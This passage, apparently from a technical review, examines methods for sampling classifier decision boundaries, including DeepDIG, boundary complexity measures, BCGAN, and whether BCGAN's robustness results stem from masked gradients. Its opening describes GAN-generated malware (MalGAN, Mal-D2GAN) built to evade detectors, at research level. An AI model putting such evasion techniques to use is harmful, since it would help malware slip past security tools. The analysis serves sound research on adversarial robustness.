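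MalGAN, an unrelated system with almost the same name, is trained to evade a detector. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, trained it to lower the probability of malice that a substitute detector assigns, and cut the real detector's detection rate to nearly zero. This misclassification loss keeps falling as the outputs cross the substitute's boundary and move further past it. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) continues this line of work with two detectors and a least-squares loss, partly because earlier GANs trained unstably. On a data set of 20,000 samples, its examples evaded detectors built with eight common machine learning algorithms.

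A higher detection rate after training on generated malware does not show that the samples were near the detector's boundary, because extra samples from deep inside the malware class can also help when real ones are scarce. A simple check would be to compute the detector's score for each generated sample and count how many are close to the decision threshold.

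## DeepDIG and measuring a boundary's shape from sampled points

DeepDIG samples the boundary between two chosen classes of a target classifier. Karimi and colleagues developed it to get the points they needed to study the boundary's shape. The method starts from real images, whereas GASTeN starts from random latent vectors. DeepDIG keeps an output only if the classifier's probabilities for the two classes differ by less than 0.0001. Every sample is therefore close to the boundary, but the method does not control where along the boundary the samples fall, which affects any measurement of shape based on them.

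### Two autoencoders and a binary search

DeepDIG needs pairs of images that lie on opposite sides of the boundary and close to it, and it makes them with two autoencoders. The first, $A_1$, takes training images $x_s$ of a source class $s$ and learns to alter them so that the classifier assigns them to a target class $t$. Its training minimises

$$L_I = \sum_{x_s} \Big( \|x_s - A_1(x_s)\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathrm{CE}\big(f(A_1(x_s)), t\big) \Big).$$

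The squared distance keeps each output similar to the original image. CE is the cross-entropy, here equal to $-\log f_t$, so the second term is the same misclassification loss that makes other generators overshoot. Karimi and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.8 after checking success rates and looking at the images.

The second autoencoder, $A_2$, learns to move the altered images $\hat{x}_t$ back into class $s$. Its loss has the same form, with $\hat{x}_t$ in place of $x_s$ and $s$ in place of $t$. On six networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, the first autoencoder left at most 1% of images in their original class, and the second returned at least 99% to class $s$.

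The images $\hat{x}_t$ are adversarial examples, which Karimi and colleagues place near the boundary but not on it, because such an example only has to be on the far side, where $f_t$ is larger than $f_s$. The loss doesn't reward a tie either. In the example of two Gaussian clouds, suppose an autoencoder is free to move the point $(1, 0.5)$ to any position $(u, 0.5)$. It then minimises $(1-u)^2 + \alpha \log(1 + e^{4u})$, and the minimum satisfies

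$$1 - u = 2\alpha\, \sigma(4u).$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the point stops at $u = -0.21$, where the classifier gives the left-hand class a probability of 0.70. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it stops at $u = 0.08$, short of the boundary. It stops exactly on the boundary only with $\alpha = 1$, and a point that started at another distance would need a different $\alpha$.

The last stage closes the gap with a binary search along the straight line from $\hat{x}_s$, the output of the second autoencoder, to $\hat{x}_t$:

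1. Take the midpoint of the two images and ask the classifier for its prediction.
2. If the prediction is $s$, the midpoint replaces the image on the $s$ side. If it is $t$, the midpoint replaces the image on the $t$ side. If it is any other class, the search fails.
3. Stop if $|f_s - f_t| < 0.0001$ at the midpoint. Otherwise go back to the first step.

In the two-cloud example with $\alpha = 2$, the second autoencoder would move the point from $-0.21$ back to 0.42. Only the horizontal coordinate matters, so the search is one-dimensional. The first midpoint is $(0.42 - 0.21)/2 = 0.105$. The classifier assigns it to the right-hand class, so 0.105 replaces 0.42, and the next midpoint is $(0.105 - 0.21)/2 = -0.0525$.

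| Step | Midpoint | Predicted class | Gap between probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | right | 0.207 |
| 2 | −0.0525 | left | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.0263 | right | 0.052 |
| 4 | −0.0131 | left | 0.026 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 12 | −0.000051 | left | 0.00010 |
| 13 | 0.000026 | right | 0.00005 |

The gap at step 12 is still just above the cut-off, so the search stops at step 13. (The midpoints alternate neatly only because 0.42 happens to be twice 0.21. The distance between the endpoints halves at every step in any case.)

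The search can't fail with two classes, but with ten, the line from a three to a seven might pass through a region that the classifier labels nine. If a midpoint lands there, the search fails, even if the regions for three and seven meet elsewhere on the line.

### Comparison with simpler line searches

The binary search works on any two images from opposite sides of the boundary, even without the autoencoders. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, had already studied points on the boundary, which they called "flip points". Karimi and colleagues describe that earlier approach as a search along lines between inputs of different classes. To test whether the autoencoders help, they compared DeepDIG with two baselines. One pairs training images of the two classes at random. The other pairs each image of class $s$ with the nearest image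 of class $t$ in embedding space, the space of feature vectors computed just before the network's last layer. The table gives the share of pairs for which the search found a boundary sample.

| Network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Embedding-nearest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional (CNN) | 98.66% | 79.33% | 86.48% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.19% | 48.48% | 22.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.60% | 12.06% | 13.62% |
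| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 73.65% | 13.96% | 38.47% |

On two FashionMNIST networks, DeepDIG succeeded for more than 93% of pairs of endpoints, while neither baseline succeeded for more than 34%. The comparison used only one pair of classes per network: ones and twos for MNIST, trousers and pullovers for FashionMNIST, and automobiles and birds for CIFAR-10. Karimi and colleagues attribute DeepDIG's advantage to its endpoints already being close to the boundary, which makes the line between them less likely to pass through a third class.

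All three methods get equally close to the boundary because they share a stopping rule. Most of the average gaps are about 0.000044, roughly as expected if the final gaps were spread evenly between zero and the rule's cut-off. Three of the printed averages are about 0.0004, but these are probably misprints, since an average can't exceed the cut-off.

The images differ more. Karimi and colleagues judged by eye that DeepDIG's samples look like ordinary digits and clothes, while the baselines produce blends in which both trousers and a pullover are visible. DeepDIG's automobiles and birds are recognisable but have lost their colours, so the autoencoders discarded at least one kind of variety.

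As with the latent search of Song and colleagues, a high success rate doesn't show that the samples are spread out. The squared-distance term discourages collapse to a single output, because that output would be far from most of the originals. DeepDIG's samples should therefore keep much of the variety of the training images, but also their uneven distribution. In the two-cloud example, nothing in training pushes the autoencoder to change a point's height, so the samples would again cluster around the middle of the boundary.

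Random pairs would concentrate the crossing points near the middle even more. If the two points are equally far from the boundary, the line between them crosses it at the average of their heights, which has a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 1 for a single height. Pairing each image with its nearest neighbour in the embedding has a different weakness, because many images of one class can share the same neighbour in the other.

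The one direct measurement of how far apart line-search samples are comes from *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026). For each of several networks, the paper found 10,000 boundary points by searching between training images of different classes, then computed the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, measured as the largest difference in any one pixel on a scale of 0 to 1. For convolutional networks, the average distance was 0.58 on MNIST and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. Only 0.02% of the MNIST distances were below 0.2. On CIFAR-10, 7.7% were below 0.2 and 4.7% were below 0.05.

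So most samples were not near-copies of each other, although a minority of the CIFAR-10 samples were. But large distances between samples don't show good coverage. At a radius of 0.2, a typical MNIST sample covers a patch that no other sample touches, and 10,000 separate patches are a negligible part of a 783-dimensional surface.

### Class changes along a line

Karimi and colleagues used DeepDIG's samples to compare the boundaries of different networks. Their first measure, input-space decision boundary complexity (IDC), counts how often the predicted class changes along straight lines between boundary samples. For two samples $x_i$ and $x_j$, they place $m$ points $p_1, \dots, p_m$ along the line and compute

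$$O(x_i, x_j) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \mathbf{1}\big[C(p_k) \neq C(p_{k+1})\big],$$

where $C$ is the predicted class. IDC is the average of $O$ when each boundary sample is joined to several others chosen at random. If the boundary is flat, a line between two of its points runs along it. If the boundary is wavy, the line passes in and out of the two classes.

The convolutional networks had an IDC of 0.037 on MNIST and 0.035 on FashionMNIST, about twice the 0.018 and 0.017 of the fully connected networks. With 100 points per line, a value of 0.037 would mean 3.7 changes of class. Scores are comparable only between measurements with the same $m$, because once the points are close enough together to show every change, doubling their number halves the score.

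Uneven sampling can greatly change the result. Suppose the boundary is a sine wave with ten full periods. If the samples are spread evenly over all ten, the line between two random samples crosses the wave about six times. If they all come from a single period, the line usually doesn't cross it. A network's boundary could therefore appear simpler because its samples cover less of it. Karimi and colleagues suggest that an engineer might choose a fully connected network for its simpler boundary, but the engineer would first have to check that the two networks' samples are equally spread out.

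They also computed IDC for all 45 pairs of digits with the convolutional MNIST network. Among the pairs that include zero, the score was highest for zero and nine, which both have a loop, and lowest for zero and five.

### Linear separation in embedding space

The other two measures use a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat surface and tries to leave a wide margin on both sides. Karimi and colleagues trained one on the embeddings $\mathcal{F}(x)$ of the training images. EDC1 is the average distance from the $n$ boundary samples to this surface,

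$$\mathrm{EDC1} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|w \cdot \mathcal{F}(x_i) + b|}{\|w\|},$$

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. EDC2 is the share of boundary samples that the SVM puts in the right class, which for these samples means the class that DeepDIG started from.

| Network | IDC | EDC1, test images | EDC1, boundary samples | EDC2, boundary samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.037 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 39.7% |
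| MNIST, fully connected | 0.018 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 58.4% |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 0.035 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 37.1% |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 0.017 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.035 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 0.038 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 38.5% |

Boundary samples were much closer to the SVM's surface than test images were. The SVM classified at least 99% of test images correctly. Karimi and colleagues first describe a high EDC2 on boundary samples as a sign of a complicated boundary, but when interpreting their results they treat a low EDC2 as the sign of complexity. Under the second interpretation, the two networks with the lowest IDC also have the simplest boundaries in embedding space.

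EDC2 probably does not measure complexity at all. DeepDIG assumes that the network's last layer is linear, so the difference between two logits is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant. The boundary between two classes, where their logits are equal, is therefore flat in embedding space, however curved it is in pixel space. The SVM's surface is also flat, at a slightly different angle, and EDC2 depends on which side of it the samples happen to fall.

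This means EDC2 also reflects how the samples are spread along the boundary. Suppose half the boundary samples started from each class, and both halves are spread along the boundary in the same way. If 70% of one half is on its correct side of the SVM's surface, then 70% of the other half is on its wrong side, so the overall accuracy is 50%. It would be 50% whatever the percentage. The 83.3% accuracy for the fully connected FashionMNIST network therefore implies that samples started from trousers and pullovers lie in largely different parts of the boundary. DeepDIG is meant to run in both directions, and this result is a good reason to do so.

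### The entropy of the eigenvalues

Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks Based on the Complexity of Decision Boundary*, aim to predict how well a network performs on new data without using a test set. They hypothesize that, of two networks that fit the same training data almost perfectly, the one with the simpler boundary will do better on new data. To sample the boundary, they search along the line between two training points of different classes, check the classifier at steps of 1/256 of the line, and keep the point with a probability closest to 0.5.

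They then apply principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in which the samples vary and the variance $v_i$ (the eigenvalue) along each. In $n$ dimensions, with $p_i = v_i / \sum_j v_j$ as each direction's share of the variance, the score is

$$\mathrm{DBC} = -\frac{1}{\log n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i.$$

The sum is the Shannon entropy of the shares. The score is 0 if all the samples lie on one straight line and 1 if they vary equally in every direction.

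For example, take a circular boundary of radius 1 in the plane, with 100 samples at its leftmost, rightmost, top and bottom points. With 25 samples at each, the variance is 0.5 in both directions, so the shares are 0.5 and 0.5 and the score is 1. With 45 each at the left and right and five each at the top and bottom, the variances are 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is

$$-\frac{0.9 \log 0.9 + 0.1 \log 0.1}{\log 2} \approx 0.47.$$

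If the samples are instead spread over a 60-degree arc of the same circular boundary, the score drops to 0.13.

Uneven sampling can also push the score up. Samples spread evenly over a flat strip in three dimensions, 10 long and 1 wide, score about 0.05. If they all come from one square in the middle of the strip, they score 0.63. The problem is worse in many dimensions, where even a perfectly flat boundary scores high when the samples cover it well. A flat boundary in 30 dimensions, with samples that vary equally in all 29 directions along it, scores $\log 29 / \log 30 \approx 0.99$. A low score may therefore mean that the samples extend in only a few directions, whatever the shape of the boundary.

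Guan and Loew noticed a related problem: a smooth circle and a lumpy one both score close to 1. They therefore compute many local scores. For each score, they pick one point from each class, find the nearest neighbours of the second point, and search along the lines from the first point to each of these. Their main results come from medical records with 30 features per tumour and from photographs of cats and dogs.

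| Data and network | Test accuracy | Median local score |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours, three small layers with dropout | 97.0% | 0.057 |
| Tumours, one layer of 1,000 units | 92.1% | 0.079 |
| Photographs, three convolutional layers | 73.0% | 0.873 |
| Photographs, one convolutional layer | 62.6% | 0.889 |
| Photographs, no convolutional layer | 58.3% | 0.897 |

More accurate networks had lower scores on both data sets. For the photographs, the order stayed the same with 3 to 30 neighbours. Rank tests on thousands of local scores gave p-values near zero, but those scores come from only five trained networks. The tests therefore show that these networks differ, but they are weak evidence that the score predicts accuracy in general. The photograph scores can't come from the formula exactly as printed. Each uses 16 samples in 67,500 dimensions, so at most 16 eigenvalues are nonzero, and dividing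 by $\log n$ would limit the score to about 0.25. The actual divisor was presumably smaller.

Guan and Loew call a low local score necessary but not sufficient for a simple boundary, because a few samples on a lumpy boundary may happen to lie in a straight line. Denser samples make this less likely. Guan and Loew favour sampling along lines between data points because this places many samples on the part of the boundary near the data, which they consider the part that matters.

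### A boundary that straightens during training

Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, studied the boundary through ordinary training images instead of boundary samples. The main example is VGG19, a large image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Yao took the embeddings of all the training cats and dogs and plotted them along their two directions of greatest variance. To colour the rest of the plane, Yao gave each position $x$ the average embedding of its nearest training images,

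$$\psi(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x_i(x)),$$

where $\phi(x_i(x))$ is the embedding of the $i$-th nearest image, and passed this average through the network's last layer.

Shortly before the network fitted the training data perfectly, at accuracies such as 99.48%, the boundary in this picture had irregular, blurred regions where cats and dogs overlapped. Once the fit was perfect, the boundary was roughly a straight line, and the first direction alone separated the training images without error. The earlier pictures were a better guide to performance on new images. Cats and dogs had the most crowded boundary of the pairs Yao plotted for cats, and they are also the pair that networks confuse most often in testing.

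The straight line is compatible with a complicated boundary in pixel space. As in DeepDIG's networks, the last layer is linear, so the boundary between two classes is flat in the full embedding space, which has 512 dimensions for VGG19. The irregular regions must come from differences between neighbouring images in the 510 directions that the picture doesn't show.

Having no samples near the boundary also makes the final picture look simpler. The finished network gave almost every training cat and dog a probability close to 1 of belonging to its class, and Yao remarks that no training images are ambiguous. The middle of the plane is therefore empty, and $\psi$ fills it with averages of images that lie well inside one class or the other. These averages would produce a clean dividing line even if the inputs between the two groups had a much more complicated pattern. Boundary samples could fill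 the gap, but only in the regions that the sampler reaches.

### Area, fragments and exact slices

Burfitt and colleagues measure complexity by the boundary's area. They draw random points from a region $U$, run a one-step FGSM attack from each point $x$, and count how often the attack finds a change of class within a small distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{Bvol}_\varepsilon = \mathrm{volume}(U) \cdot P\big(d(x, A(x)) \le \varepsilon\big),$$

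where $A(x)$ is the nearest adversarial example that the attack finds. This estimates the volume of a thin layer around the boundary, which for small $\varepsilon$ is close to $2\varepsilon$ times the boundary's area. It is in principle a lower bound, because the attack may miss a nearby boundary.

They trained networks with different amounts of dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. For convolutional networks, the area near the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. In a second version of the measure, $U$ consists of small boxes around 10,000 line-search samples. Uneven sampling affects this version because parts of the boundary with more samples get more boxes and so more weight in the total.

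The first version avoids this problem because its boxes surround the training images and the random points fill the boxes evenly. The points that pass the test lie in a layer of nearly constant width, so they should sample the boundary inside the boxes nearly evenly, except where the attack fails. Burfitt and colleagues used these points only to estimate area. They would not be very realistic as boundary samples, since most boxes allow every pixel to change by up to 0.2.

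Another approach is to count class regions on flat slices through the input space. Somepalli et al. (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, found that a network just about large enough to fit its training data divides these slices into many small regions, while much narrower and much wider networks produce relatively few. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, tested whether the number of regions predicts performance. For each network, they drew 500 planes, each through three training images of the same class, evaluated 2,500 points per plane, and averaged the number of connected regions.

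On the held-out half of a standard benchmark for predicting how well networks generalise, the count scored 17.0. The share of the plane's area that the network assigned to classes other than that of the three images scored 25.9, close to the best earlier measure's 27.3. Neither measure needs boundary samples, but both depend on the choice of planes and miss any region that falls between grid points.

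For some networks, sampling error within a slice is avoidable. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the exact boundary on a two-dimensional slice for networks made of piecewise linear units such as ReLUs. It cuts the slice along the lines where units in the first layer switch on or off, then cuts each piece along the lines for the second layer, and so on. The boundary is straight within each final piece, so the method can produce any number of points that provably lie on it.

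It is then easy to cover the boundary within the slice evenly by choosing a segment with probability proportional to its length, then a random point along it. The choice of slices still determines which parts of the boundary can appear, so this doesn't give even coverage of the whole boundary. The sampled images also aren't always ambiguous. On an MNIST slice, some samples from the boundary between twos and threes were clearly threes, which Humayun and colleagues take as a sign that the boundary is in the wrong place.

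Measures computed from training data can also miss complexity elsewhere. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) derives a complexity score from the second derivatives of the training loss and acknowledges that the score may miss a more complicated boundary far from any training sample.

Resistance to attack may require a complicated boundary, although most of this work treats a simple one as desirable because it tends to go with accuracy on new data. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) compared three ordinary neural networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has a more complicated boundary that stays further from the data. The nearest-neighbour classifier was much more robust, and the networks' boundaries were far simpler than robustness required. Adversarial training moves a network's boundary away from the data. On MNIST, *Understanding the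 Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the average distance from image to boundary was nearly twice as large after adversarial training as after standard training.

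## Boundary Conditional GAN and training on boundary samples

Sun and colleagues tried to use boundary samples to protect classifiers against more kinds of attacks than adversarial training does. Their method, the Boundary Conditional GAN (BCGAN), trains a generator to produce images near a target classifier's decision boundary, then retrains the classifier on them. They reported that the retrained classifier lost almost no accuracy under attack, which is hard to believe for reasons discussed later.

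### The argument from directions

An attacker who can move an input a distance $r$ can usually cross the boundary in a range of directions. In the plane, if the boundary is a straight line at distance $h$ from the input, these directions span an angle of $2\arccos(h/r)$. With $h = 1$ and $r = 1.2$, the angle is 67 degrees. Moving the line back to $h = 1.1$ narrows it to 47 degrees.

Sun and colleagues expect training on boundary samples from all along this range to push back the boundary throughout it. No feasible number of samples can cover the boundary around every training image, so the argument holds only if the classifier generalises from the parts of the boundary that have samples to the parts that don't.

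### A penalty from outlier detection

BCGAN is an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN) with one extra term. Its generator minimises

$$L_{\text{AC-GAN}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, f(x))\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, f) = -\log c - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{k=1}^{c} \log f_k,$$

where $U$ gives each of the $c$ classes the same probability and $f$ is the target classifier. The first term keeps the images realistic and recognisable as the class that the generator was asked for. The second is smallest where the target classifier gives all classes equal probability. The full procedure has four steps:

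1. Train the target classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze it, and train the AC-GAN with the extra penalty.
3. Generate boundary samples, label each with the class that the generator was asked for, mix them with clean training images and train the classifier further.
4. Attack the retrained classifier.

The samples come from the boundary of the original classifier, which moves during the third step. Adversarial training avoids this problem by running a new attack at every step.

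With two classes, the penalty is 0 for a prediction of (0.5, 0.5) and 0.51 for (0.9, 0.1). In terms of the logit gap $g$, it equals $\log\cosh(g/2)$, which is about $g^2/8$ near the boundary. Because the penalty acts like the squared gap there, a generator that balances it against realism has the same uneven ideal distribution.

Lee, Lee and colleagues introduced the penalty in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) to help classifiers recognise inputs unlike their training data. They cite a finding that MNIST classifiers can be 91% confident about random noise. Their boundary is the outer edge of the data, where real images become rare. Their generator produced images near that edge, and the classifier, trained alongside it, learned to give those images equal probabilities for all classes.

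This raised a house-number classifier's rejection rate for unrelated scene photographs from 46.3% to 98.9%, with the classifier accepting 95% of real house numbers. Equal probabilities are a sensible target for such photographs, because an image of no known class should not resemble any one class more than the others. But an image on the boundary between a four and a nine should resemble both digits and none of the other eight.

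### What the penalty does with ten classes

The table gives the penalty for four predictions over ten classes. The last column gives an alternative penalty that compares the prediction with an equal split between two chosen classes.

| Prediction | Penalty, all ten classes | Penalty, chosen pair |
|---|---|---|
| One class at 0.99, the rest equal | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| One class at 0.90, the rest equal | 1.8 | 1.6 |
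| Two classes at 0.495, the rest equal | 3.2 | 0.01 |
| All ten classes at 0.1 | 0 | 1.6 |

In the first two rows, the chosen pair includes the leading class. The original penalty is higher for an exact tie between two classes than for an image that the classifier assigns to one class with 90% confidence. The penalty for a tie rises as the classifier gives less probability to the other eight classes, and it reaches 10.6 when they share a total probability of one in a million. The penalty is therefore among the highest for images that people also find ambiguous between two digits but would not mistake for any other.

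Three round clouds of points in the plane illustrate the effect on coverage. Each has a standard deviation of 1 and is centred 2 from the origin, at equal angles. The best classifier's boundaries between the three classes are rays that meet at the origin. The midpoint between two clouds lies on a ray, 1 from the origin, and has a penalty of 0.62. A point on the same ray but 3 from the origin has a penalty of 2.6, while a point halfway from the origin to the centre of one cloud has a penalty of only 1.0, although the classifier is 91% sure of its class. Gradient descent on the penalty therefore moves samples along the rays and gathers them at the origin.

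For even coverage, this penalty is worse than one that leaves samples where they first reach the boundary, because it is lowest where all ten classes tie. On MNIST, a tie between two classes typically has 783 dimensions and a tie between all ten has 775, so the ten-way tie has no area within the boundary. The realism term keeps the generator from reaching it, since an image that could equally be any of ten digits probably looks like none of them. The generator is therefore likely to produce too many smudged images with several plausible classes and too few clean two-way ties.

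The alternative in the last column is

$$\mathrm{KL}(U_{s,t} \,\|\, f) = -\log 2 - \tfrac12 \log(f_s f_t),$$

which is lowest where classes $s$ and $t$ share all the probability equally. A generator that received a pair of classes as its input could then visit all 45 boundaries between ten classes. This would fix the choice of boundary, but not the spread of samples along each one.

### A test of coverage in the plane

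Sun and colleagues demonstrated closeness to the classifier's boundary only on a toy problem with two Gaussian clouds. Their plots show generated points near the boundary, at distances that depend on $\beta$. They gave no such evidence for images, such as the share of generated digits with nearly tied class probabilities. They also did not measure coverage of the boundary.

In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) came closest to testing coverage, using the version by Lee and colleagues. They noticed that the original two-dimensional demonstration used a classifier already trained on points around the edge of the data, so the generator only had to find places that the classifier had learned to treat as uncertain. They trained both networks together, without that prior training, on two clouds centred at $(-10, 0)$ and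 $(10, 0)$.

Vernekar and colleagues found that even after much tuning, the generated samples came close to the edge of the data but lacked variety and didn't cover the whole edge. They suggest that the loss rewards samples where the classifier is uncertain without requiring the generator to cover all such regions. Their experiment isn't a direct test of BCGAN, because it concerns the outer edge of the data and a classifier that changes during training. But BCGAN uses the same pair of losses, so it may well have the same weakness.

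A follow-up, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019), used the training data to vary the generated samples instead. It used a variational autoencoder to estimate the surface on which the images lie, then shifted training images a random distance off that surface. It also drew latent vectors evenly from the surface of an ellipsoid around each class and decoded them.

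With both methods set to accept 95% of real digits, a classifier trained on these images with an extra "none of these" class mistook 1.6% of handwritten letters for digits, compared with 31.0% for the method of Lee and colleagues. Vernekar and colleagues take this as evidence of better coverage. It may be, but they changed the labels as well as the samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. Sampling evenly on the ellipsoid also doesn't ensure even sampling in pixel space.

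### A generator that avoids ambiguous images

BCGAN builds on AC-GAN, which is poorly suited to this task because its auxiliary classifier rewards images that are easy to classify, and these mostly lie far from any boundary. Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* that even if the generated images as a whole match the data, this reward can pull the generator towards a solution in which each image appears only under the label that the auxiliary classifier ranks highest.

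They demonstrated this with two overlapping groups of MNIST digits. One contained zeros and ones and the other contained zeros and twos, so a zero did not indicate which group it came from. Half of the data were zeros, but the AC-GAN generated fewer of them as the weight on the auxiliary classifier grew. Adding a second classifier that the generator competes against restored the right proportions. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (2021) similarly concludes that the original AC-GAN objective reduces variety within each class even when the generator already matches the data.

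So two terms in BCGAN pull against each other. Suppose the auxiliary classifier agrees with the target classifier, and leave realism aside. For an image that should show class $y$, the generator then minimises $-\log f_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, f)$. The minimum has

$$f_y = \frac{1 + \beta/c}{1 + \beta},$$

with the remaining probability split equally among the other classes. With two classes, $f_y$ is 0.75 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.55 for $\beta = 10$, so samples stop on their own side and approach the boundary as $\beta$ grows. With ten classes and $\beta = 10$, the intended class has a probability of 0.18 and each of the other nine has 0.09. Such an image is highly uncertain, but it isn't on the boundary, because one class still has twice the probability of any other.

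Sun and colleagues say that more diverse samples gave more robustness, but they give no figures. They also suggest that a conditional GAN may partly avoid mode collapse, but Gong and colleagues cite reports that AC-GANs with many classes produced nearly identical images within most of them. If diversity matters as much as Sun and colleagues believe, a natural next experiment would be to try a different conditional generator.

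### Labels for ambiguous images

A classifier needs a label for each boundary sample it trains on, but the right label is often unclear. Adversarial training can reuse the label of the real image that was attacked, because the change is small. BCGAN generates images from scratch, so the only label available is the class the generator was conditioned on.

At an exact tie between two classes, the effects of these labels cancel out on average if the generator gives both labels equally often. Training on the label "three" raises the logit for three by an amount proportional to ½, and training on "seven" lowers it by the same amount. Uniform labels, which Lee and colleagues use for images outside the data, would also have no effect there, since the classifier already predicts an equal split.

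Useful information must therefore come from labels that favour one side. In BCGAN these labels largely reflect the auxiliary classifier's judgement, so retraining pulls the target's boundary towards the auxiliary classifier's. This helps only if the auxiliary classifier is right more often where the two disagree, but both learned from the same training images. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that wrongly labelled samples reduce accuracy. After retraining, accuracy on clean images fell from 99.2% to 97.7% on MNIST and from 90.9% to 85.4% on FashionMNIST.

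Samples that stay on their own side of the boundary raise a different problem, because training on them can make the classifier more confident without making it harder to fool. In the two-cloud example, with the class probability $\sigma(4x_1)$, samples at the balance point for $\beta = 1$ lie about 0.27 to the left and right of the boundary, and each has a probability of 0.75 for its own label. If further training raises this to 0.99 on both sides, the slope of the logit goes from 4 to about 17, but the boundary does not move. Steeper scores can also interfere with attacks that use gradients, which is one possible explanation for BCGAN's results, though Sun and colleagues did not test it.

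The best label depends on why the classifier is undecided. If a person can clearly see a three, training on a firm label corrects the classifier. If the image could be either a three or a seven, an even split between the two is more accurate. If it shows no digit at all, the extra class that Vernekar and colleagues recommend makes more sense. In their toy problem, a classifier trained with uniform labels near the data was still highly confident about many points far away, while one with the extra class rejected them. But using that class along the boundary between threes and sevens would make the classifier reject some real digits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends reporting how a defence's rejection threshold affects accuracy on clean data.

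### The reported robustness

Sun and colleagues retrained classifiers for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared retraining with other defences. Defensive distillation trains a second classifier on the softened predictions of the first. Defense-GAN uses a generator to clean each input before classifying it. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the last column gives the average smallest change needed to fool it.

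| Training | Clean | FGSM, 0.01 | FGSM, 0.03 | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 44.9% | 23.0% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.16 |
| PGD adversarial training | 76.2% | 68.3% | 54.3% | 38.9% | 34.4% | 0.41 |
| Defensive distillation | 84.9% | 75.7% | 75.5% | 75.1% | 0.0% | 1.84 |
| Defense-GAN | 44.0% | 43.1% | 42.3% | 41.8% | 42.2% | 0.12 |
| BCGAN | 80.9% | 80.3% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.7% | 2.00 |

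On these numbers, BCGAN had more than twice the accuracy of PGD adversarial training under the two strongest attacks, and higher clean accuracy. Its accuracy also barely changed under attack on the other data sets. On MNIST, it was 97.7% without an attack and between 97.3% and 97.5% under every attack. On FashionMNIST, the Carlini–Wagner attack seemed to raise accuracy from 85.4% to 85.9%, presumably because Sun and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 test images.

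The last column is hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues don't state which measure of distance they used. It can't be the largest change to any pixel on a scale of 0 to 1, because a change of 0.5 can turn any image solid grey, so the average could not be near 2. An average of 2.00 would be possible with straight-line distance. They also describe searching all perturbations to a certain precision, which is impossible for an image with 3,072 numbers. The search must have covered only some directions, and if it followed unhelpful gradients, it would have overestimated the distance. The high score for distillation is another reason to doubt the column, because the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced that defence's accuracy to zero.

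They also plotted the predicted classes on flat slices around individual images. The region of the original class was larger after retraining. But one direction of each slice followed an averaged gradient, so the slice could easily miss a closer boundary in another direction.

### Masked gradients

A classifier has masked gradients if adversarial examples exist but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects to defences that depend on masking because they exploit weaknesses in some attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

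Multiplying the logits by a constant is enough to produce the effect. In the two-cloud example, the point $(1, 0.5)$ has a logit gap of 4. Multiplying all logits by 30 increases the gap to 120 without moving the boundary. But the gradient of the loss now contains a factor of about $e^{-120}$, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. FGSM takes the sign of zero and leaves the point where it is. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses logits instead of probabilities, so it still finds the boundary 1 unit away. Distillation has the same pattern in the table, with 75.1% accuracy under PGD and 0.0% under Carlini–Wagner.

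The problem was widespread when Sun and colleagues designed BCGAN. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable. They defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on such gradients. They also listed five warning signs of this problem, which the next table compares with BCGAN's results.

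| Warning sign | BCGAN |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | Roughly equal: 80.2% accuracy under both FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 |
| Attacks without gradients beat attacks with them | No test |
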